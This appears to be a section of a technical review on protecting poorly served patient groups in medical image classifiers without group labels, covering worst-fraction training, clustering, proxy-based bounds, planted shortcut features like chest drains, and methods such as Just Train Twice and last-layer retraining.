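Even with perfect records, the method fails if the minimum group size, α, is too small. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021) show in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* that the number of groups is irrelevant, because the worst possible group of a given size always consists of the highest-loss cases. A developer therefore only has to choose the minimum size. The paper also proves that below a critical size, the optimal classifier gives every patient the same score of 0.5.

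Suppose the best possible classifier would misdiagnose 8% of patients, because some diseased patients have images that look healthy and some healthy patients have images that look diseased. Among 1,000 patients, that is 80. We can pair each of them with an ordinary patient whose image looks the same but whose diagnosis is the opposite. Half of these 160 patients have the disease whatever the image shows, so no classifier can beat a coin flip on them. If α is 16% or less, the worst-fraction loss therefore cannot fall below that of a coin flip. A classifier that scores everyone at 0.5 reaches this minimum.

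For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the critical size is

α* = 2 × average over images of min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability of disease given the image. This is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. The proof covers cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the score and the true diagnosis. A network that memorises its training images can avoid the coin flip during training, but the limit it reaches there does not carry over to new patients.

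Martinez and colleagues saw the same thing in experiments on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their algorithm used no racial labels, and the table shows its accuracy by race for three choices of α:

| Minimum group size α | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 86.9% |
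| 25% | 65.0% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| 15% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 65.5% |

A smaller minimum group size α protects more groups in theory, but it lowered accuracy for every group. Black people made up 9.6% of the data, so a guarantee that covers them requires a smaller α than any in the table. Part of this drop may come from how Martinez and colleagues compute error rates. They draw each answer at random with the probability that the classifier gives it, so scores near 0.5 lower the measured accuracy even if they still rank people correctly.

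The algorithm of Martinez and colleagues limits some of the damage by keeping a small weight on every case. Among classifiers with the same worst-fraction loss, it aims for the one that serves everyone else best. At a minimum group size of 15%, its accuracy for White people was 62.3%, compared with 55.5% for the method of Hashimoto and colleagues. Martinez and colleagues also prove that when developers train without a known group's labels, the extra loss in the worst group is at most the optimal worst-fraction loss minus the average loss of standard training. If the optimal worst-fraction loss is 0.69, the cross-entropy of a coin flip, and the average loss is 0.25, the extra loss is at most 0.44.

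One way to avoid both noise and coin flips is to protect fewer sets of patients. In Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, only groups that a simple function can describe count. A second network, the adversary, receives each case's features and its recorded label and produces a number f between 0 and 1. The weight of case i is then

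weight of case i = 1 + n × f_i / Σ f

where n is the number of cases and the sum runs over all of them. The classifier learns to minimise the weighted loss, the adversary learns to maximise it, and the two take turns. If the adversary gives 0.9 to 100 cases and 0.1 to the other 900, the weights are 6.0 and about 1.6, and the 100 cases receive 30% of the total weight instead of 10%.

Randomly mislabelled cases have little in common, so a simple adversary has trouble singling them out. It can more easily pick out a region of the data where the classifier often fails. In experiments with income, law school and criminal records, Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best and that the method raised worst-group AUC, though it did worse when the labels were noisy. Martinez and colleagues point out that there is no proof the adversary finds the worst group it could describe.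 When they gave it a larger network, the classifier usually moved towards the coin flip. The adversary therefore has to be too simple to single out mislabelled cases but still able to find regions where the classifier often fails, and its strength is harder to interpret than a minimum group size.

### Protecting clusters of similar images

Clustering restricts the possible groups much further. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, take a trained network's embeddings, fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them, and assign each image to its most likely cluster. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters sets their number. They then train a classifier with a penalty that can be the average loss in the worst cluster. Their Lemma 1 states that this worst-cluster loss is an upper limit on the loss of any demographic group:

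average loss in group G ≤ max over clusters k of R_k

where R_k is the average loss in cluster k. The proof assumes that every demographic group is an exact union of clusters, so that each cluster lies either wholly inside the group or wholly outside it. The group's loss is then a weighted average of the losses of its clusters, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If a group consists of one cluster of 100 cases with a loss of 0.1 and another of 200 cases with a loss of 0.3, its own loss is 0.23, which is below 0.3.

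Without this assumption, the lemma is false. For example, two clusters might each contain 20 cases with a loss of 0.8 and 80 with a loss of 0.05, so each has an average loss of 0.2. If a demographic group consists of the 20 worst cases from each cluster, its average loss is 0.8, which is four times the lemma's limit and can't be detected from the cluster averages.

Masroor and colleagues' own data contradict the lemma's central clustering assumption, although they call their assumptions mild. They found seven clusters in HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images. If the clusters matched sex exactly, each would be all male or all female, but the share of men ranged from 39% to 70%. The share of patients aged 60 or under ranged from 24% to 79%. Their scores for how well clusters match demographic groups were 0.49 for sex and 0.22 for age in HAM10000, 0.10 for skin type in Fitzpatrick17k,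 and 0.35 for age in a set of mammograms. They conclude that the clusters mainly reflect visual structure. The HAM10000 clusters differed most in the share of malignant lesions, which ranged from 0% to 66%.

The bound would also hold under the weaker assumption that, within each cluster, members of a demographic group have the same average loss as the cluster as a whole. The group's loss is then again a weighted average of cluster losses, however the group is spread across the clusters. The counterexample violates this assumption as badly as possible, because the group contains only the worst cases from each cluster. Clusters that match sex and age poorly could therefore still protect men, women and older patients, but developers need group labels to check. Trials with hidden labels have tested this, and Lemma 1 can't explain any success they had.

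Using more clusters does not solve the problem. If every image were its own cluster, every group would be an exact union of clusters and the lemma would hold for every group, but the limit would be the highest loss of any single patient. That limit is useless as a guarantee and very sensitive to a single wrong label.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, worst-cluster training would have no advantage over standard training. Martinez and colleagues note that when groups depend only on the input, as clusters of embeddings do, the ideal classifier is the same however much weight each group gets. The best score for any image is the probability of disease given that image, and giving its cluster more weight does not change this probability. Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of real networks and datasets, for instance because extra weight makes a network learn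 a rare kind of image better.

### What proxies leave undetermined

Developers who care about a particular group can use a proxy for it. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, study how much one can learn from a proxy about differences between groups. They assume two datasets that both contain the proxy information. One also contains the algorithm's decisions and the true outcomes, and the other also contains people's true groups. Nobody can link the people in one dataset to those in the other.

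They prove that the size of a disparity is generally impossible to determine from such data unless the proxy information perfectly predicts either the group or the outcomes. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because several different disparities fit the same data equally well. Suppose the two datasets together give these figures for 1,000 patients:

| Proxy's answer | Patients | Truly in group B | Classifier's errors |
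|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Group A | 900 | 10 | 70 |

Nobody knows which patients in each row the classifier got wrong. In the first row, 10 patients belong to group A, so they account for at most 10 of the 20 errors, and group B has between 10 and 20. In the second row, group B has between 0 and 10 errors. Group B therefore has between 10 and 30 errors in total among its 100 patients, and group A has the rest of the 90 errors among its 900. The error rates could range from 10% in group B and 8.9% in group A, a gap of about 1 percentage point, to 30% and 6.7%, a gap of about 23 points. Even though the proxy is right about 98% of patients, the data are consistent with either a trivial disparity or a severe one.

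The general argument is the same. For each value of the proxy, a table of two groups by two decisions has four unknown cells. The known totals supply only three independent equations, which leaves one cell free to vary. The Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities give its range:

max(0, b + e − t) ≤ errors in group B ≤ min(b, e)

where t is the number of patients with that proxy value, b is how many of them belong to group B, and e is how many errors the classifier made on them. Kallus and colleagues use these inequalities to compute the smallest range that contains every disparity consistent with the data.

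The range narrows to a single number if we also assume that, among patients with the same proxy value, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the true group. In the example, group B then has an expected 18.8 errors and the gap is 10.9 points. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption too unrealistic for most uses. It is particularly doubtful when the proxy and the classifier's prediction are both based on the same scan, since a blurred or badly positioned image could cause errors in both.

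Their two case studies show how much the conclusions depend on the proxy. In the first, they used county and income as proxies for race in 14,903 US mortgage applications. The ranges of possible differences in approval rates were so wide that they could not rule out equal rates. In the second, they used two genes as proxies for race in 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a drug against blood clots whose proper dose varies widely. An algorithm recommended either a high or a low dose. The data clearly showed that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others. But they could not tell whether Black or White patients did better, even when they used both the genes and the patients' other medications as proxies.

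### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, use proxies to bound how much too high or too low a classifier's scores are within each group, rather than comparing groups. They prefer this to equal error rates because forcing equal false alarm rates across ages, for instance, could reduce sensitivity to breast cancer in older women, who have it more often.

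Let f be the classifier's score and Y the true diagnosis, 1 for disease and 0 for none. Let g be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The first measure is

AE(f, g) = | average over all patients of g × (f − Y) |

A group's AE is its share of patients multiplied by the gap between its average score and its disease rate. If a group makes up 10% of patients and its average score is 0.30 when half of its members have the disease, its AE is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. A classifier is multiaccurate to within 0.05, for example, if the AE is at most 0.05 for every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, so the list can include women, Black patients and Black women.

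Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. Suppose half of the same group gets a score of 0.2 although 40% of them have the disease, and the other half gets 0.8 although only 60% do. The AE is zero. Multicalibration prevents the cancelling by checking each score separately:

ECE(f, g) = average over scores v of | average of g × (f − Y) among patients with score v |

The expected calibration error (ECE) here is 0.02. Multicalibration is therefore the stricter requirement, but neither condition guarantees good worst-group accuracy. For example, if 30% of a group has a disease and the classifier gives every member a score of 0.30, it is perfectly calibrated for that group, but its AUC there is 0.5, no better than chance.

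Without group labels, nobody can compute g. Bharti and colleagues replace it with a proxy ĝ and assume that the proxy's developer knows its error rate, err, the share of all patients for whom ĝ differs from g. They also use the classifier's mean squared error, MSE, the average of (f − Y)², which requires no group labels. The proof for AE runs as follows:

1. Write g as ĝ + (g − ĝ). The AE is then at most | average of ĝ × (f − Y) | + | average of (g − ĝ) × (f − Y) |, because the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes.
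2. The first of these terms is AE(f, ĝ), which developers can compute from the proxy.
3. The second is at most the average of |g − ĝ| × |f − Y|. The factor |g − ĝ| is 1 where the proxy is wrong and 0 elsewhere. Since |f − Y| is never more than 1, this average is at most err.
4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives another limit on the same average, the square root of the average of (g − ĝ)² times the average of (f − Y)². This equals √(MSE × err).

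Both limits hold, so the smaller one does too:

AE(f, g) ≤ AE(f, ĝ) + min( err, √(MSE × err) )

The same bound holds for ECE, with the first steps of the proof carried out separately for each score. The square root is the smaller term only when MSE is below err, that is, when the classifier predicts the disease better than the proxy predicts the group. With an MSE of 0.01 and a proxy error of 0.04, the added term is 0.02 instead of 0.04. With an MSE of 0.10 and a proxy error of 0.02, the added term equals the proxy error, 0.02.

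Developers can lower the bound by recalibrating the classifier for the proxy groups. The algorithm that Bharti and colleagues use finds the proxy group and score with the largest error, weighted by the number of patients affected. It moves those patients' scores to the observed rate of disease and repeats until the remaining errors are small. The adjusted classifier has to predict each new patient's sex and race from the X-ray before it can give a score, so it no longer uses these predictions only for group totals.

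They tested the method on 127,118 CheXpert images, with classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The 14 groups were defined by sex, race and combinations of the two, and networks predicted both attributes from the X-rays. For a decision tree trained on features from a general-purpose image network, adjustment lowered the certified limit on the ECE from about 0.42 to 0.13. The limit was about 0.11 for a logistic regression on the same features and about 0.12 for a network trained directly on the X-rays, and these two classifiers barely needed adjustment.

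The decision tree improved a lot, but it was badly calibrated to begin with. For the stronger models, the ECE measured on the proxy groups was only about 0.03, so most of the certified limit came from errors in the proxies. The largest listed proxy error was 0.092, for White patients, and adding it to 0.03 gives roughly the reported totals. Better calibration can therefore lower the limit by at most about 0.03. Lowering it further would require better proxies or a classifier with a much smaller mean squared error.

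### Small groups and the size of the bound

Both measures average over all patients, including those outside the group. They therefore multiply the error inside a group by the group's share of patients. To find out what a certificate says about the group's own members, one has to divide by that share:

average bias inside the group ≤ certified AE limit / group's share

Dividing the limit by a group's share of patients gives the average bias it allows within that group. A limit of 0.12 allows an average bias of up to 0.24 in a group with half of all patients. For a group with 2%, the result is 6, although the average bias can never be more than 1. A limit of 0.12 therefore holds automatically for any group with less than 12% of patients, however biased the classifier is for that group.

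Using a separate limit for each group is of limited help. For a group with a 2% share and a proxy with an error of 0.02, the added term alone, divided by the share, allows an average bias of 1, so the certificate rules out no level of bias. A proxy that never assigned anyone to the group would do equally well. Its error would also be 0.02, since it would be wrong only about the 2% who belong there, and its AE would be zero because its group would be empty.

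The certificate allows very large biases for some groups in CheXpert. Black patients make up about 5% of the full dataset, and the proxy error for them was 0.039. If their share was similar in the images that Bharti and colleagues used, the added term allows their scores to be 78 percentage points too high or too low on average. For Black women the proxy error was 0.020, and if they make up half of the Black patients, the term allows 80 percentage points. Nobody has suggested that the classifiers' actual biases are anywhere near this large.

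A small number of true group labels would achieve far more. If a hospital recorded the race of 200 randomly chosen Black patients and the classifier's mean squared error among them was 0.10, the hospital could estimate the classifier's average bias for Black patients to within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

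## Experiments with planted biases

When a method raises worst-group accuracy on ordinary hospital data, it is hard to tell why, because nobody knows what made the classifier fail that group. Researchers get around this by planting a bias in the training data, so that a chosen feature, such as a pacemaker or a mark in the corner of the image, appears with the disease far more often than it should. They then test on images in which the feature and the disease are unrelated. Since they know which cases the feature will mislead the network about, they can check whether a method helped those cases. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a typical design, in which artificial features correlate with the diagnosis in the training images and are equally common in both classes in the test images. Bissoto and colleagues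 use planted artefacts to check an algorithm that searches for failing groups.

### A sex gap that came from chest drains

Chest X-ray classifiers often detect a disease better in one sex than in the other, and training on more images of the worse-served sex may not close the gap. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using CheXpert and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For pneumothorax in the NIH images, the AUC was higher for men even when the network had trained only on women. In CheXpert, the AUC was higher for women.

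Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue caused the performance gap between the sexes, because it can leave the lungs underexposed. To test this, Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. A biological cause should also produce a gap that favours the same sex in both datasets, and this did not happen. They concluded that something specific to the datasets was responsible, but could not identify it.

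Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely answer. They clustered the images and compared the clusters that the network handled best and worst, which differed in how many patients had a chest drain. The network gave higher scores to patients with a drain whether or not they had a pneumothorax, and drains were not equally common in the two sexes:

| Collection | Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
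|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | With pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert | With pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert | Without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In the NIH collection, a larger share of men than women with a pneumothorax have a drain, which makes the men's disease easier to detect. In CheXpert, a larger share of men than women without a pneumothorax have a drain, which causes false alarms. These differences would explain why the gap favours men in the NIH collection and women in CheXpert.

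Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert. At the natural drain rates, the AUCs for men and women differed significantly (p < 0.001). When the team made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). Drains seem to account for most of the gap, but a smaller one could still exist, since only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels.

Olesen and colleagues found a second cue in networks that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among patients without atelectasis, ECG wires were visible in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. The networks had apparently learned to treat the wires as a sign of disease. Olesen and colleagues suggest that the wires also explain the sex gap for atelectasis, but they did not repeat the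 balancing test to check this.

Rebalancing by sex had failed because it does not change the share of drains within each sex. Rebalancing often does little in other cases too. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A network that detects pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR did equally well on older patients whether its training data contained no older patients or only older patients. For skin lesions, leaving out all images from one source lowered accuracy on that source by almost 10 points. A group's share mattered more when the network's embeddings already separated that group from the others. Whether the group had been small or badly served beforehand was a poor predictor of how much its share mattered.

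### Choosing groups when the cause is known

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), an earlier paper led by Alloula, recreated the drain problem experimentally. The team trained 306 models on four datasets: handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities, online comments and the X-rays in CheXpert. For the X-rays, the diagnosis Y was pleural effusion, the spurious feature A was a pacemaker, and the third attribute S was sex. In the training data, pacemaker and effusion were either both present or both absent in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex were equally common.

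They then ran four methods that need group labels and changed only the groups. GroupDRO and resampling both reweight the data, with resampling drawing equally from every group. Domain-independent training gives each group its own final layer, and CFair pushes the embeddings of different groups to be similar within each diagnosis.

The reweighting methods raised AUC by more than 0.07 with some groupings and lowered it by up to 0.08 with others. Grouping by S gave worse results than standard training in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method. Groupings built around A generally helped, while the others, including random groups, generally didn't.

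The next table gives worst-group accuracy across S, which for the X-rays means the accuracy in whichever sex the network serves worse. The figures are averages over all four datasets and both reweighting methods:

| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy across S |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.705 |
| S | 0.694 |
| A and Y, with half the labels wrong | 0.741 |
| A and Y | 0.779 |
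| A, Y and S | 0.792 |

Here, grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis, with no record of sex, protected the worse-served sex much better than doing nothing. Grouping by sex alone, the natural choice, was no better than doing nothing. Adding sex to the pacemaker and diagnosis groups improved the result by only another 0.013.

This result is encouraging for proxies. A perfect record of S gave 0.694 and a badly corrupted record of the cause gave 0.741, so a noisy guess at why the classifier fails can help more than accurate data on an attribute that doesn't cause the failure.

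### Why grouping by sex cannot remove the link

Reweighting changes how much each group counts, but it leaves the mix of cases inside the group alone. The team measured what this allows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With eight combinations that should each make up 12.5% of the data, it is

divergence = Σ 0.125 × ln( 0.125 / p_i )

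where p_i is the share of combination i after reweighting. The eight combinations come in four pairs with equal shares:

| Combinations (two of each) | In training | After grouping by A and Y | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sex, follows the link | 23.75% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| First sex, contradicts it | 1.25% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| Second sex, follows the link | 20% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Second sex, contradicts it | 5% | 20.0% | 12.5% |

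Because each row stands for two combinations, its logarithm counts for 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. Before any reweighting, the calculation is

0.25 × (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527

Each sex already makes up half of the training data, so weighting the sexes equally leaves the divergence at 0.527. Any other weighting would increase it.

Grouping by A and Y gives four groups. Patients with neither a pacemaker nor an effusion make up 43.75% of the data, as do those with both, while the two groups that contradict the link make up 6.25% each. Raising or lowering each group to 25% produces the middle column of the table, and the divergence is

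0.25 × (−0.082 + 0.916 + 0.090 − 0.470) = 0.113

The link between pacemaker and effusion is now gone overall. What remains is an imbalance between the sexes, because most of the cases that contradict the link come from the second sex. Grouping by all three attributes removes that as well and brings the divergence to 0. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give 0.344 before reweighting. Its printed results match the order used here.)

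Grouping by pacemaker alone also leaves the divergence at 0.527, since half of the training patients have one. A record of the cause therefore helps reweighting only when it is combined with the diagnosis. Two groups, one of cases that follow the link and one of cases that contradict it, are enough to give the same divergence as four groups, 0.113.

The calculation predicts the experimental results well. Across all four datasets, the lower the divergence a grouping could reach, the higher the AUC on unbiased test data. For the digits, the correlation between divergence and AUC was still −0.97 for GroupDRO and −0.99 for resampling when the link was weakened from 87.5% of cases to 77.5%.

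Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, had already shown that GroupDRO can fail when groups mix cases that follow a link with cases that contradict it. Their example works for two hospitals of equal size, each with drains in half of its patients. At the first, everyone with a drain has a pneumothorax, and so do half of the patients without one. At the second, half of the patients with a drain have a pneumothorax and nobody else does. If the second hospital gets weight w and the first gets 1 − w, then

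share with pneumothorax among patients with a drain = 1 − w/2

share with pneumothorax among patients without a drain = ½ − w/2

The difference is 50 percentage points for every value of w. Giving more weight to the hospital where drains are a less reliable sign of pneumothorax also makes the absence of a drain a more reliable sign of health. Zhou and colleagues address this by weighting individual cases within each group as well as the groups themselves.

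### Choosing a model with the wrong groups

Developers can also try to infer which cases contradict the link. Just Train Twice does this by giving extra weight to the training cases that a first network got wrong. It needs no group labels in training, but Alloula's team found that its success depended on how they chose the final model. On CheXpert, standard training had an AUC of 0.740. Just Train Twice had an AUC of 0.734 when they chose the model by overall validation accuracy and 0.791 when they chose it using groups defined by A and Y.

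Oddly, choosing with groups by sex also gave 0.791, while choosing with all eight combinations gave only 0.682. The finest grouping, which was the best for training, was therefore the worst for choosing a model. The smallest of the eight groups may have too few validation images to measure accuracy reliably. These numbers are also rather uncertain because each setting had only three training runs, so they are weak evidence for using sex labels to choose a model when sex is not the cause.

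### How much noise group labels can take

The result with half the labels wrong is less reassuring than it looks. The team drew the wrong labels in proportion to how common each group was in the training data. If these draws were random, some were right by chance, and only about 30% of all labels ended up wrong. The kind of error matters even more than the rate. Labels for the two groups that contradict the link are rare, so few cases that follow the link would receive one by mistake. Slightly more than half of the cases with such a label would really contradict the link. Reweighting would then raise the share of contradicting cases from 12.5% to 31%, compared with 50% for perfect labels.

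Now suppose that 30% of the pacemaker records are flipped at random, from yes to no or from no to yes. The overall error rate is the same, but ordinary cases are so numerous that they make up three quarters of the cases that appear to contradict the link. Reweighting raises the true share of contradicting cases to only 15%, hardly better than no reweighting.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove a general version of this for random flips. They assume that each group's embeddings form a symmetric cloud of the same shape and that the developers retrain only the last layer. Under these assumptions, the advantage of balancing the groups shrinks steadily as the flip rate rises and disappears at 50%. In their numerical example, each of the two minority groups makes up 2% of the data. With 5% of group labels flipped, more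 than half of the cases labeled as belonging to a minority group don't belong to it, and balancing raises each minority group's true share to 11% instead of 25%. On several public datasets, 5% noise was enough for their own method, which uses no group labels in training, to beat the best methods that do.

An experiment on photographs of faces supports the same conclusion. *FairSplit* (2026) measures the gap between two groups in how often a network gives the positive answer. With standard training, the gap was 52.8 points. Training with group labels reduced it to 28.3 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, but gave no benefit when 30% were wrong, with a gap of 53.1 points. When 30% of the labels were deleted instead, the gap was only 28.0 points.

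A developer with an uncertain proxy may therefore do better to leave doubtful cases unlabelled than to guess. Another option is to give each case a probability of belonging to each group, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) does in its extension of GroupDRO.

### Guessing which patients have a drain

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, used a proxy for the cause on chest X-rays. CheXpert has no drain labels, so they trained a drain detector on a small labelled subset, and it had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They ran it on CheXpert's frontal X-rays and kept only images with very high or very low scores, which left out doubtful cases. They then built a training set in which 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not.

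A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 on test cases where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis and 0.23 on those where it did not. The network therefore usually scored a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above one with a pneumothorax and no drain.

Their remedy leaves the network as it is and adjusts its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, as though the disease were equally common in both groups. The standard formula for such an adjustment is

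adjusted score = a·r / ( a·r + b·(1 − r) ), with a = π*/π_g and b = (1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)

where r is the original score, π_g is the share of group g that has the disease in the training data, and π* is the common share that replaces it. Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax and 25% of those without, and π* is 50%. A score of 0.60 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.40 for one without becomes 0.67, so the two patients swap places. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted the adjustment to validation images.

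The AUC on the misleading cases rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network had learned real signs of pneumothorax that its reliance on drains had masked. The AUC on the other cases fell from 0.995 to 0.73, as one would expect of a classifier that can no longer use the drain.

The adjustment overcorrected in two networks already trained on other medical images. Their AUC rose to 0.85 and 0.90 on the misleading cases but fell to 0.69 and 0.73 on the others, so they did better when the drain was misleading. The CheXpert test set had only 100 images, and its drain labels were guesses too. The method also requires the clinic to know whether each new patient has a drain, which is probably easier to establish than race because a person can see the drain on the X-ray.

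Automatic drain labels can still be poor. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used such labels for NIH patients without a pneumothorax. They report that three of the five images they inspected showed a drain that the labels missed. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the detector that produced the labels was trained only on patients with a pneumothorax, so failures on other patients are not surprising. Developers most need to find these missed drains, because they make patients without a pneumothorax look ill.

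### Biases that nobody has planted

The planted links are stronger than the real one in CheXpert. In the experiment by Alloula's team, 87.5% of the training cases followed the link. In CheXpert, about half of the patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and roughly four fifths of the others don't, so about 65% of cases would follow the link in a set with equal numbers of patients with and without a pneumothorax. Results on digit images with a weaker planted link suggest that the choice of groups still matters when 77.5% of cases follow it, but none of these experiments tested a link as weak as the one in CheXpert.

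The team also knew the cause in advance, which a hospital does not. Weng and colleagues did not find the drains, even though they had accurate sex labels, two large datasets and a plausible theory about breast tissue.

The results on grouping cover only spurious correlations. A classifier can also fail a group because the group's images are harder to read or because its patients' recorded diagnoses are wrong, and grouping by the presence of a pacemaker would fix neither problem. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied wrong labels in networks that outline structures in an image, by planting systematic errors in the training outlines. Fairness penalties, methods that remove group information and standard remedies for noisy labels all failed to close the resulting gap between groups. A method that kept the group information and used the group with cleaner labels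 as the reference for everyone reduced the gap in overlap with the correct outline from 21.0% to 8.9%.

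## Trials that learn from errors or from inferred cohorts

Researchers have run trials with hidden group labels on methods that learn from a first network's errors and on methods that protect inferred cohorts.

### Just Train Twice

A network's early mistakes often fall on the groups it serves worst. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these mistakes in place of group labels:

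1. Train a first network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect all the training cases that it gets wrong. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set with several copies of each case in the error set and one copy of every other case.
4. Train a second network on the new set.

Training of the first network has to stop early because a large network eventually memorises its training cases, which would leave the error set empty. If training stops too early, the network still misclassifies cases in every group. On the waterbird task, the method worked best when the first network was trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data.

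The worst-served group in that task is waterbirds photographed on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. The error set contained roughly 257 images, of which about 49, or 19%, were from this group. With 20 copies of each image in the error set, the group would make up about 10% of the new training set. More copies would raise that share, but never above 19%, because the other images in the error set would be copied too.

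Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% for the birds and from 47.2% to 81.1% for hair colour. It lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% for the birds and from 95.6% to 88.0% for hair colour. GroupDRO, which had all the group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for the birds and 88.9% for hair colour.

Worst-fraction optimisation also concentrates on high-loss cases, but its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% and 64.4%. It reselects the highest-loss cases at every step, and the share of waterbirds on land among them swung between 1% and 10%. Just Train Twice also got worse when Liu and colleagues updated its error set too often. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes and 77.1% with updates every 10. They do not know why a fixed error set works better.

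Replacing every image in the error set with a random image from the same group barely changed worst-group accuracy, which fell from 86.7% to 86.0%. The mix of groups in the error set therefore mattered much more than the particular images.

The results on medical images are less consistent. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, ran seven tests in which a misleading feature went with the diagnosis in training. In the pneumonia tests, for example, most X-rays with pneumonia came from MIMIC-CXR and most healthy ones from the NIH collection. The table gives the overall AUC:

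| Diagnosis and misleading feature | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Ada-ABC | GroupDRO (with labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, data source (99% link) | 0.592 | 0.644 | 0.780 | 0.797 |
| Pneumonia, data source (95% link) | 0.671 | 0.718 | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Pneumonia, data source (90% link) | 0.698 | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| Pneumothorax, sex | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.836 | 0.849 |
| Pneumothorax, sex (link reversed) | 0.829 | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.844 |
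| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 0.814 | 0.803 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Heart disease risk, age | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.742 | 0.621 |

Just Train Twice helped in all three pneumonia tests but had a slightly lower AUC than standard training in three of the other four tests. In the drain test, its AUC for pneumothorax patients without a drain was 0.736, compared with 0.753 for standard training. That difference is within the variation between runs, but the result is no evidence that the method protects the patients most at risk.

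Ada-ABC, the team's method, did better. Alongside the main network, it trains a set of classifiers that are deliberately biased by a loss that favours easy cases. The main network learns to agree with these classifiers where they are right and to disagree where they are wrong. It therefore learns from the many cases that follow the misleading link, which methods that mainly upweight errors can underuse.

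### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a misleading feature may also have learned the real signs of disease, as the network that relied on chest drains had. Deep feature reweighting, a method from 2022, tries to recover them without retraining the whole network. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, describe the original version:

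1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the embedding into a score, and fit a new last layer to the balanced images.
4. Repeat with ten random draws and average the results.

Only the held-out images need group labels. Developers could instead use groups predicted from the image, or balance the held-out images by diagnosis, which they always know. LaBonte and colleagues tested balancing by class on four everyday tasks. On average, it achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting, compared with 76% without balancing.

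On the bird task, balancing by class did about as well as balancing by group (92.6% and 92.4%). Land and water backgrounds were already equally common within each class of the held-out images, so balancing the classes also balanced the groups. On the hair-colour task, where the held-out images were as skewed as the training images, balancing by class reached only 73.7%, compared with 87.0% with group labels.

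They also tried holding back 5% of the training data and retraining the last layer on it with balanced classes. On three of the four tasks, this beat class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 points in worst-group accuracy. The method used no group labels, even to choose the model. They leave the reason for the gain open, since the 5% had the same imbalance between groups as the rest.

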